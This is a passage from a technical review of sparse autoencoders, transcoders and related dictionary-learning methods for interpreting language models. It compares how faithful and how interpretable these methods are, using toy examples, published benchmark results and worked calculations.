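$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2) = 1.5$$

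Now suppose an SAE has two latents but can activate only one on each input. If its latents point along the true features, it reconstructs (1, 0) exactly. On (1, 1) it has to leave out one feature, so it captures 1 of the input's squared length of 2. On average it captures 1 out of 1.5, or two thirds.

Another SAE keeps the latent (1, 0) but replaces (0, 1) with the blend $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. It reconstructs (1, 0) exactly using only the plain latent, and (1, 1) exactly using only the blended latent, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$. But the blended latent mixes the two features, and the plain latent is inactive whenever feature 2 appears, even though feature 1 is still present. Researchers who switched off the blended latent on (1, 1) to remove feature 2 would also remove feature 1.

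Both latents could still look interpretable to a rater. The blended latent is active exactly when feature 2 is present, so the description "feature 2" perfectly predicts when it is active. The rater sees only text and activations, so they wouldn't know that half of the latent's squared length lies along feature 1. All the examples that activate the plain latent contain feature 1, so "feature 1" seems to be a good description of that latent.

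Inactive examples could reveal the gap in the plain latent, but in a real corpus they rarely would. If these two kinds of input made up 1% of the text and the rest contained neither feature, only about 0.5% of the extracts that fail to activate the plain latent would contain feature 1. With 50 random inactive extracts, a judge who follows the description "feature 1" would make 0.25 mistakes on average, giving a balanced accuracy of about 0.997.

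A looser limit on L0 only partly solves the problem. If the SAE can use 1.5 latents per input on average, the true pair also reconstructs everything, so the blend no longer has a lower error. But a penalty on the sum of the activations still favours the blend, because at perfect reconstruction that sum averages $\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2) = 1.5$ for the true pair and $\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\sqrt{2}) \approx 1.21$ for the blended pair.

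### When L0 is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that trained SAEs blend features in a similar way. Their smallest toy model had five features in 20 dimensions. Each was present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 (the average number of features present) was 2. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions exactly. When they started an SAE at this correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the co-occurring feature's direction.

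When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations negative, the latents picked up a negative amount of that direction instead. Negative correlations are very common in language because most topics rarely occur together. They suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" only because the two topics rarely occur together.

A larger toy model had 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0, even though all the trained SAE's latents mixed features together. At an L0 of 1 or 2, trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the ones built from the true features, but their latents barely resembled those features. Training recovered the true features only at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 18, some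 latents were mixed, but many were still correct.

Starting training with too low an L0 also did lasting damage. An SAE whose L0 rose gradually from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end, while one whose L0 came down from 20 to 11 learned the correct features.

These results undermine a standard way of comparing designs. Researchers usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the SAE with the lower error at equal L0. Below the true L0, they would choose a blended dictionary over the correct one, as in the two-feature example.

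How much this matters in practice depends on whether SAEs for language models have too low an L0. Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign. In SAEs with 32,768 latents, they measured how far sampled activations lie along each latent's direction. Most latents should be unrelated to a given input, so the middle-ranked value (roughly the 16,000th highest) should be close to zero. Mixed latents raise it. In the toy model, this value was lowest at the true L0.

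On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the score rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Accuracy on more than 100 sparse probing tasks also peaked at an L0 near 200. Most of the public SAEs they checked have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

The evidence from language models is weaker than the evidence from toy models. On layer 5 of Gemma, the projection score had no clear minimum, only a long, shallow stretch above an L0 of 200. On layer 12, at an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, so there may be no single correct L0 for a whole dictionary. The tests covered only a few layers, and the toy features were all at right angles, without superposition. Probing and the projection score agree, which is encouraging, but both are proxies.

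Karvonen and colleagues found that autointerp scores often rise as L0 falls, although we might expect the opposite if SAEs with a low L0 have more mixed latents. A possible explanation comes from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which used artificial activations built from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The data included correlated features and a hierarchy in which a specific feature occurs only if its general parent does. *SynthSAEBench* measured how well each latent's activity matched that of its closest true feature. Lowering L0 raised precision and reduced recall, so latents were active on fewer inputs without the feature but missed more inputs with it. Interpretability tests are good at detecting low precision, because the active examples then look mixed, but they often miss low recall.

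In the same benchmark, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance of the five designs tested but recovered the true features poorly. These SAEs choose their latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits the rest of the activation. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the SAEs explained even more variance and recovered the features less well, probably because their flexible search exploits overlaps between feature directions.

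### Gated SAEs: better reconstruction, similar interpretability

Some designs improve reconstruction without any obvious cost. In 2024, a common complaint about SAEs was that the sparsity penalty shrinks activations. Suppose one latent could reconstruct a value of 1 perfectly with an activation of 1. With $\lambda = 1$, training minimises

$$(1 - z)^2 + z$$

which is lowest at $z = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the SAE reconstructs half the true value. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, divided the encoder's job in two. In a Gated SAE, one part decides which latents are active and another estimates how strongly. The penalty applies only to the part that decides.

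Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than ordinary ones at the same L0 on Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model. They typically needed about half as many active latents for a similar loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to make the comparison fair on training compute. Correcting the shrinkage in an ordinary SAE closed only a small part of the gap, so the Gated SAEs must also have learned better directions for reconstruction. If better reconstruction brings latents closer to the network's own features, these directions should have been easier to interpret.

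Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this with human raters, who saw latents in random order without knowing which SAE they came from. Five people rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven people rated 192 from Gemma-7B. Raters tried to explain each latent's behaviour, especially on its strongest examples, and said whether it was interpretable by answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0, and paired each Gated latent with an ordinary one from the same layer and part of the model that the same person had rated.

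| Model | Latents rated | Average advantage of Gated SAEs | 90% interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 150 | Not given | −0.07 to 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-7B | 192 | Not given | −0.04 to 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Both | 342 | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.060 |

The estimate slightly favours Gated SAEs, but the study was too small to rule out that the two designs are equally interpretable. The results make it unlikely that Gated SAEs are much less interpretable. By mistake, people rated the latents from Gemma's attention layers separately and knew where they came from, but this did not tell them which design had produced each latent. The ratings relied mostly on strong activations, so they may have missed differences at weaker ones.

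### Matryoshka SAEs: worse reconstruction, better-separated concepts

Matryoshka SAEs give up a little reconstruction to reduce splitting and absorption. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

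Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $M$ is the list of group sizes. The full loss also has a term that revives dead latents. Early latents have to cover as much as possible, so they tend to represent general concepts, while later ones can specialise.

In the two-feature example, suppose both latents can be active together and the plain latent comes first. If the plain latent is inactive on (1, 1), its average error on its own is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2) = 1$. If it is active there, the error is only 0.5. The nested loss therefore penalizes inactivity on (1, 1). There is still some reason to blend the two features, because tilting the plain latent slightly towards feature 2 would lower the total loss further.

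Bussmann and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on an artificial hierarchy of features. In the ordinary SAE, the latent for a parent feature did not activate whenever one of its child features was present. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent latent stayed active, and the latent directions closely matched the true feature directions.

On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs scored lower than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on loss recovered at equal L0. But with 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, they did best on five of the eight tests: absorption, sparse probing, the Paris and Tokyo editing test that Korznikov and colleagues also used, and two tests that remove a concept by switching off latents. One of the removal tests starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse profession with gender, because all the professors in its training data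 were men and all the nurses were women. Researchers switch off about 20 latents related to gender and measure how much better the classifier recognises professions. As the dictionary grew, this score generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs but fell for most other designs, probably because splitting had spread gender over more latents.

Matryoshka SAEs often had no advantage above an L0 of 200. They also had none on the profession test in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and gender less clearly. The five tests measure how well latents isolate concepts that researchers chose in advance, not how easily someone can describe a typical latent, and Matryoshka SAEs did not win on the autointerp score.

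The pattern was the same on the SynthSAEBench data, where the features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered these features best, despite explaining relatively little variance. However, their best F1 score was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for simple classifiers trained with the correct labels. Matryoshka SAEs had no such advantage in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, perhaps because those features were independent and the nested loss had no hierarchy to preserve. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same useful latents in every training run or at every sparsity level.

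### Skip transcoders: better on both scores

Skip transcoders are the clearest counterexample to a necessary trade-off. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear map to an ordinary transcoder:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

The first term is the usual sparse set of latents. The second, the skip connection, multiplies the MLP's input by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the output. Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and the skip connection can handle that part, which a few active latents approximate poorly.

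They compared skip transcoders with SAEs trained on the outputs of the same MLPs, with the same data, dictionary size and number of active latents. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested descriptions of about 500 latents from each. Each pair in the table lists the SAE's result first.

| Model | Active latents | Fuzzing (%) | Detection (%) | Loss increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6, 86.4 | 70.2, 80.9 | 1.10, 0.73 |
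| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8, 86.9 | 67.2, 81.1 | 0.79, 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4, 89.5 | 72.7, 83.8 | 0.49, 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2, 85.7 | 71.7, 79.4 | 1.50, 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5, 84.6 | 75.8, 79.6 | 1.60, 0.53 |

Skip transcoders did better in every comparison, and their descriptions also held up better on weak activations. The differences are much larger than those between many SAE designs, which are only a few hundredths of a point.

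Nearly all the gain in interpretability came from the new training target. On Pythia-160M with 32 active latents, changing from an SAE to a plain transcoder raised the fuzzing score from 74.6% to 85.4%, but it also raised the loss increase from 1.10% to 1.23%. The gain in faithfulness came entirely from adding the skip connection, which cut the loss increase to 0.73% and barely changed the fuzzing score.

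The comparison may be unfair, because the skip connection is active on every input rather than sparse, and the autointerp score ignores it. Paulo and colleagues left its analysis for later work, so part of the computation has moved into a component that nobody has interpreted. An SAE can't use a skip connection in the same way, because its target is its own input, and a linear map could simply copy that input and leave nothing for the latents to do. However, the skip matrix is the same for every input, which should make it easier to study than error terms that change from token to token.

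The SAEs may also have been weak baselines on Gemma, where they explained only 16 to 22% of the variance at the four layers tested, compared with 67 to 82% for skip transcoders. That can't account for the results on Pythia-160M, where the SAEs explained 76 to 99% of the variance and the gap in autointerp scores was wider. On both models, the transcoders' latents are computed from the MLP's input and the SAEs' latents from its output. Some of the gap could arise because patterns in text are easier to recognise from the input. The experiment does not test SAEs trained on the residual stream, which are more common.

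Other measures favour skip transcoders less clearly. On Gemma, SAEs did better at sparse probing in the three layers with results for both. On Llama, SAEs had less absorption in six of eight layers, although the uncertainties were often around 20 percentage points. Dunefsky and colleagues' blind ratings also differed much less between transcoders and SAEs than these automated scores do. Still, a decomposition can improve on single-layer loss and on its latents' autointerp scores at the same time. The case for this is weaker if we count the skip connection as something that also needs interpreting.

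### Binary latents: a gain that depends on the average

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tried to make latents easier to interpret by allowing only two activation values, 0 and 1. This removes weak activations, which are often hard to interpret in ordinary latents. The exact strengths of ordinary activations might also carry information that no description mentions.

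Quirke and colleagues compared binary and ordinary latents in skip transcoders trained on SmolLM2-135M. The binary latents matched or beat the ordinary ones on average fuzzing score at every layer and sparsity level tested, but inserting them into the model increased its loss more. When each latent was weighted by how often it was active, the ordinary latents scored slightly higher. Binary latents therefore appeared to trade faithfulness for interpretability only when every latent counted equally.

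The two averages differ because binarisation produced a few latents that were active very often, one of them on more than half of all tokens. No ordinary latent was active on more than 10% of tokens. These frequent latents were mostly uninterpretable, and Quirke and colleagues suspect that they hold the information that weak activations would otherwise carry.

In a dictionary of 10,000 latents, a latent that is active on half of all tokens gets 0.01% of the weight in a plain average over latents. But if 32 latents are active on each token, it accounts for about 1.6% of all activations. Someone trying to explain what the model does on a particular token would meet such latents far more often than the plain average implies.

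## Training on the model's output instead of its activations

All the dictionaries in the previous section learned to copy one layer's activations. Researchers can instead insert a dictionary into the model and train it to keep the model's predictions the same. Because this training targets the output directly, it should give a closer output match at a given sparsity. It is less clear whether the latents stay interpretable, or whether the model still reaches its output in the same way.

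### Three training losses

Braun and colleagues compared three ways to train an SAE at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers. Local training minimizes the usual loss, the squared error at layer $l$ plus a sparsity penalty $\phi \lVert z \rVert_1$ on the latent activations $z$.

End-to-end training keeps the penalty but drops the squared error. The reconstruction replaces the activations, the later layers run with their weights frozen, and the loss compares the resulting prediction $\hat{y}$ with the original prediction $y$:

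$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Nothing in this loss requires the reconstruction to resemble the activations it replaces. Braun and colleagues worried that an SAE could exploit some transformation in a later layer that the network normally leaves unused, or uses for another purpose. Their third loss therefore adds the squared error at all the later layers, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, where $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ and $a^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ with and without the SAE:

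$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

This downstream variant still has no error term at layer $l$, so the SAE can leave out whatever the later layers don't use. Its extra term is a compromise, because it may also push the SAE to keep features that matter little to the output.

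### Fewer latents for the same loss in GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. These three from layer 6 raise the model's loss by similar amounts:

| Training | L0 | Latents in use | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

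Both kinds of output training cut the number of active latents (L0) by about half or more. L0 fell from 74 to 33 or 36 in layer 2, depending on the kind of training, and from 163 to 62 or 70 in layer 10. At equal L0 in layer 6, the output-trained SAEs increased the loss by less than 45% as much as the local SAE did. Output training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but the extra compute does not seem to explain the gap, since local SAEs did not improve noticeably with twice as much data or a larger dictionary.

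Local dictionaries must therefore represent some things that the model's output doesn't depend on. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) supports this by describing replacements for MLPs that match the model's output better than transcoders do but reconstruct the activations much worse. Adding more terms to those replacements improved the reconstruction but left the KL divergence unchanged.

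Braun and colleagues checked interpretability by simulation on about 200 latents per SAE. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a description of each latent from its five strongest examples, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used the description to predict the latent's activations on 20 strongly activating examples. They scored only the local SAEs and the downstream variant. In the table, a positive number means the downstream variant scored higher, and brackets give 95% intervals.

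| Layer | SAEs with similar L0 | SAEs with similar loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| 6 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| 10 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

At similar L0, the downstream SAEs were more faithful by the loss measure and about equally interpretable. At similar loss, they were more interpretable in two of the three layers. In layer 6, both comparisons use the same downstream SAE and differ only in the local SAE, whose L0 rises from 43 to 69. A local SAE needs more active latents to reach the same loss, and SAEs with a higher L0 often get lower autointerp scores. The downstream SAEs' advantage at similar loss is therefore probably due to sparsity rather than better latents.

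The study found no sign that SAEs that match the output better are less interpretable. But it was too small to rule out a modest difference at equal L0, and it used only strong activations.

Latents in the local SAE pointed in more similar directions than those in the downstream variant, which suggests more feature splitting. One group of local latents distinguished "led by", "stop by", "posted by" and "killed by", while the corresponding downstream latents were active on "by" or "from" in many different contexts. But the downstream variant had many more latents for the token that separates documents, 48 against 2 in one cluster, so it was not coarser in every case.

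### How the purely end-to-end SAE changes later layers

The purely end-to-end SAE used the fewest active latents, but its activations in later layers were far from the original ones. Its latents also changed when Braun and colleagues repeated the training with another random seed, apparently because many different sets of latents can produce nearly the same output. The downstream variant largely avoided both problems, and both it and the local SAE learned similar directions each time.

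Part of the mismatch is in scale. After the first token of a text, the purely end-to-end SAE's reconstructions in layer 6 averaged 31% of the original length, compared with 56% for the downstream variant and 92% for the local SAE. In layer 10, the purely end-to-end SAE's reconstructions averaged 15%. This shrinkage can leave the output largely intact because GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it.

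The shrinkage still disturbs the computation, because later layers add their own outputs to the shorter vector. Suppose the original vector has length 10 and the next layer adds one of length 2, a fifth as long. If the SAE shrinks the original vector to 3.1, the added vector is nearly two thirds as long and influences the total much more. When Braun and colleagues corrected for scale, the end-to-end SAEs matched the later activations much better, but the differences between the three kinds of training remained.

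Since training now targets the output directly, a small loss increase is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it was for a local SAE. Braun and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that we should prefer explanations that account for more of the network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that. This is a good reason to use the loss in training, but we then need another test of whether the SAE preserves the computation.

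### Adjusting a dictionary or a model after local training

Output training need not last the whole run. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, combined KL divergence with the squared error at the SAE's own layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

The factor $\alpha$ changes with every batch so that the two terms have equal size. Some SAEs trained with this loss for all 500 million tokens, and others switched to it for only the last 25 million. On Gemma-2-2B, switching late matched or beat using the loss throughout with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, but did worse with 20.

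Although their losses were similar, the SAEs with full output training did notably worse on several SAEBench tests. They had more absorption and lower scores on the Paris and Tokyo editing test and on both tests that remove a concept. These tests don't measure how easy latents are to describe, but the gap suggests that SAEs that match the model's output almost equally well can learn quite different latents.

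Karvonen suspects that the order of the training data contributed to the gap. Local training can shuffle activations from many texts, while output training has to process the tokens of a text together. But all the SAEs in this comparison were trained on the data in the same order, so the order could explain the gap only if it harms output training more than local training.

The late switch had mixed effects on existing SAEs. ReLU SAEs improved at sparse probing and the editing test but got worse at removing gender information. TopK SAEs changed less and roughly in the opposite direction: they improved at concept removal and got worse at editing. A very small correction to the SAE's weights produced more than half of the improvement in loss. Much of a local SAE's effect on the output therefore seems to come from a simple error, which training can fix without learning a new dictionary.

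Another option is to change the model instead of the SAE. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, added small trainable matrices to a model's frozen weights and trained them until the model with the SAE gave nearly the same output as the original. On the Gemma models, this removed 30 to 55% of the increase in loss caused by inserting the SAE. For one SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the autointerp score was 0.830 with the adapted model and 0.832 without.

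The gain in faithfulness did not reduce interpretability, but this was almost guaranteed because the SAE's weights never changed. Its latents could respond differently only through small changes in the layers before it. A separate, more informative measurement showed that adapting the model brought the activations after the SAE slightly closer to those of the original model. Training on the output therefore doesn't have to change how the model computes it, although in this case it also altered the network that researchers wanted to explain.

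Chen and colleagues also show how quickly errors build up when a model contains several SAEs. With seven inserted into Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 7.83, and training the added matrices reduced it to 2.78. When researchers train many parts together, later parts can learn to correct the errors of earlier ones.

### Transcoders that correct one another's errors

Bushnaq and colleagues tested for such corrections in transcoders. They replaced all four MLPs of a small language model at once and trained the transcoders on the KL divergence of the output, with 8, 16 or 32 active latents per layer. Replacing several layers raises the question of what each transcoder should receive as input, which they answered in three ways:

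- With clean inputs, every transcoder reads the residual stream as the original model computed it.
- With error-propagating inputs, every transcoder reads the altered stream, including the errors from earlier replacements.
- In single-layer replacement, only one MLP is replaced at a time and the rest of the model is untouched.

A transcoder that reproduced its MLP exactly would do equally well in all three. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders under each protocol and then tested them under the others. These are the loss increases for per-layer transcoders:

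| Training protocol | Same protocol in the test | Different protocol in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with error-propagating inputs |
| Error-propagating inputs | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| Single-layer replacement | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four inserted |

A loss increase of 0.18 divides the geometric mean of the correct token's probability by about 1.2, while an increase of 2.9 to 3.5 divides it by 18 to 33. The pattern was the same for cross-layer transcoders, but the loss increase for the parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues barely depended on the protocol.

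An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the residual stream is a single number that starts at 1, and each of two MLPs adds a copy of its input. The first MLP takes the stream from 1 to 2, and the second takes it from 2 to 4. Now suppose sparsity limits the first transcoder to adding only 0.5, which leaves the stream at 1.5.

With error-propagating inputs, the second transcoder reads 1.5 and has to add 2.5 to reach the correct output. It therefore learns to add 1.67 times its input. With clean inputs it reads 2 but the stream still holds 1.5, so it again has to add 2.5, which is now 1.25 times its input. Neither matches the real MLP, which adds exactly its input. The table gives the final value in each test, where the correct answer is 4:

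| Second transcoder | Error-propagating inputs | Clean inputs | Second MLP replaced alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the MLP exactly | 3.00 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| Trained with clean inputs | 3.38 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Trained with error-propagating inputs | 4.00 | 4.83 | 5.33 |

When transcoders replace both layers, an exact copy of the second MLP gives the wrong model output, and a less accurate copy gives the right one. Training on the output would therefore favor the less accurate copy. Someone who used that copy to interpret the second MLP would conclude that the MLP amplifies its input more than it does.

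Bushnaq and colleagues interpret their results to mean that each transcoder learned a mixture of its MLP's computation and a correction for the predictable errors of the others. Unfamiliar inputs are probably not the main cause of the failures. The transcoders trained one layer at a time were also trained on clean inputs, so an altered stream was unfamiliar to them too, but their loss rose much less, by under 1, when all four were in place.

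The single-layer results also show that the output loss alone doesn't cause the brittleness, because those transcoders were trained on KL divergence too, but had no other transcoders to correct. With all four in place, training them separately gave a worse but more stable result than training them jointly under a matched protocol.

### Coherence and agreement between random seeds

Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection, with a language model as the judge, to compare the interpretability of transcoder latents. Both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had less coherent latents after end-to-end training than after local training.

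They also trained each kind of decomposition from different random seeds and measured how well the results agreed. For every direction $u$ in one set $A$, they found the most similar direction $v$ in the other set $B$ and averaged the cosine similarities:

$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{u \in A} \max_{v \in B} \cos(u, v)$$

A value of 1 would mean that every direction reappeared exactly.

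| Decomposition | Similarity across seeds |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, local training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, local training | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder, end-to-end training | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, end-to-end training | 0.35 |
| Parameter decomposition, input vectors | 0.52 |
| Parameter decomposition, output vectors | 0.48 |
| Parameter decomposition, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
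| Parameter decomposition, groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |
| Parameter decomposition before training, input vectors | 0.13 |
| Parameter decomposition before training, output vectors | 0.13 |
| Parameter decomposition before training, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |

The figures for whole subcomponents are lower partly because both the input and output vectors must match. If each has a similarity of 0.5, for example, the subcomponent's similarity is 0.25.

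For per-layer transcoders, changing from local to end-to-end training nearly halved the similarity between random seeds. This agrees with the instability that Braun and colleagues found in purely end-to-end SAEs. Training to match the output seems to leave more freedom in the choice of latents than training to match the activations. If several transcoders can split the computation and compensate for each other's errors in different ways, each seed may lead to a different split.

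Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these numbers. A network may have many equally faithful decompositions, so two runs could disagree without either being wrong. Two local transcoders could also agree closely without being faithful, if both reproduce the same patterns in the activations, including ones the model never uses.

### Whether less interpretable latents are the price of faithfulness

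End-to-end transcoders can match the model's output closely, but their latents are less coherent than those of local transcoders. The model's real computation may be hard to interpret, and local training may obscure this by producing tidier latents. Karvonen raises this possibility for SAEs, where training on the output might find representations that are closer to what the model uses but too entangled to score well on current tests.

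The protocol tests are evidence against this explanation for transcoders. If end-to-end training had found the true but messy computation of each MLP, the transcoders should have kept working when their inputs changed from an altered stream to a clean one. Instead, their loss increase grew by roughly a factor of 3 to 20. They matched the output better under the protocol they were trained on, but they were poor copies of the individual MLPs. A latent that partly encodes a correction for another transcoder's error may well be active on an odd mixture of texts, and that mixture would reflect the replacement rather than the model.

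The end-to-end transcoders did well on the output measure but badly on a test of mechanistic faithfulness, so greater faithfulness does not by itself explain the lower intruder scores. Nor is it proven that the corrections caused the drop in coherence, because Bushnaq and colleagues did not measure how much of each latent was devoted to them. Karvonen's suggestion also remains open for SAEs trained on a mixture of output and activation error, because nobody has run these tests on them.

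Local training does not guarantee mechanistic faithfulness either. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a transcoder that computes absolute values by a different mechanism from the network it imitates. The usual sparsity penalties can be another cause of unfaithfulness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model to show that they can favour replacing a chain of steps with shortcuts. A post on the same work, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, adds preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

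### Why the 2024 and 2026 results may differ

The two sets of experiments scored different training methods, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether output training harms interpretability. In 2024, Braun and colleagues scored only the downstream SAE, which has to keep later activations close to the original, and not the purely end-to-end SAE. The 2026 transcoders were trained without this requirement, so they were closer to the end-to-end SAE. That SAE already had two of the same problems. It matched the model's internal activations poorly, and its latents changed with the random seed.

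The number of replaced layers may also matter. The GPT-2 experiments inserted one SAE into a frozen model, so it could not learn to correct another dictionary's errors. The number of layers can't be the whole explanation, since the purely end-to-end SAE altered the later activations on its own. Karvonen's SAEs also did worse on several tests, although each was the only one in the model and had an error term at its own layer.

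The two studies also used different interpretability tests. Simulation on strong activations may miss incoherent behaviour at weaker ones, and its scores are noisy. Intruder detection measures whether the examples share any pattern. One study trained SAEs and the other transcoders, with different models and sparsity rules.

Neither study distinguished between these explanations. Applying intruder detection to Braun and colleagues' three SAEs would show whether the choice of test matters. Training the four transcoders with an added error term for the activations at each layer would show whether keeping them close to the model's activations makes their latents more coherent.

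## Using the model's own neurons and weights

SAEs and transcoders are separate networks trained to approximate the model, so their latents can contain corrections and shortcuts that the model does not have. Researchers can avoid this by using the model's own neurons or pieces of its weight matrices as units. Together, these units reproduce the model with little or no error. But there are far too many to read, so researchers study only the few that matter most on a given input, and those few only approximate the model.

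### Neurons as ready-made latents

An MLP already has the same form as a transcoder. Leaving out a constant term, its output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Some researchers therefore describe an MLP as a key-value memory. The weights that decide when a neuron fires are the key, and $v_i$ is the value. These units need no training, and their sum has no reconstruction error.

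Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much learned dictionaries improve on such units. They ran the SAEBench tests on the neurons of five language models and on public SAEs and transcoders for the same layers. They also tested a sparse version that keeps only the ten most active neurons on each token, and the neurons of a model with random weights. These are the averages for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 9,216 neurons:

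| Units | Explained variance | Autointerp score | Sparse probing | Absorption (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.087 |
| Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.025 |
| All neurons | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.000 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.000 |
| All neurons, random weights | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.007 |

On the autointerp score, the learned dictionaries scored 0.07 or 0.08 higher than the full set of neurons, but only 0.01 or 0.02 higher than the ten most active neurons. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the SAE likewise scored 0.82, the top ten neurons 0.81 and all neurons 0.75. Ye and colleagues note that the differences between methods were typically much smaller than the variation between seeds and layers. The SAE led more clearly on the test that removes gender information from a classifier of professions (0.17 against 0.04),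 but they found that score highly unstable.

However, no version of the neurons is both perfectly faithful and almost as interpretable as SAE latents. The full set reproduces the layer exactly, but its autointerp score is only 0.03 above that of a random network. The top ten neurons nearly match the SAE on autointerp but explain less than a quarter as much variance.

Ye and colleagues also did a human evaluation, in which one of them examined 200 units from the same layer, 50 of each kind, without knowing where each came from. For every unit, the rater read the ten texts that activated it most and decided whether it responded to a surface pattern, such as a particular word, or to a broader concept.

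| Units | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten most active neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Out of 50 units of each kind, 15 SAE latents and 14 neurons had clear patterns, so the SAE latents were no easier to interpret than the neurons. The transcoder had 27 latents with clear patterns. Chance would not easily produce a gap that large, but most of the extra latents responded to surface patterns. The rater also guessed the source of each unit, and was right for 86% of the ordinary neurons, which had small and very variable activation values. For the other three kinds, the rater was right only 13 to 28% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%.

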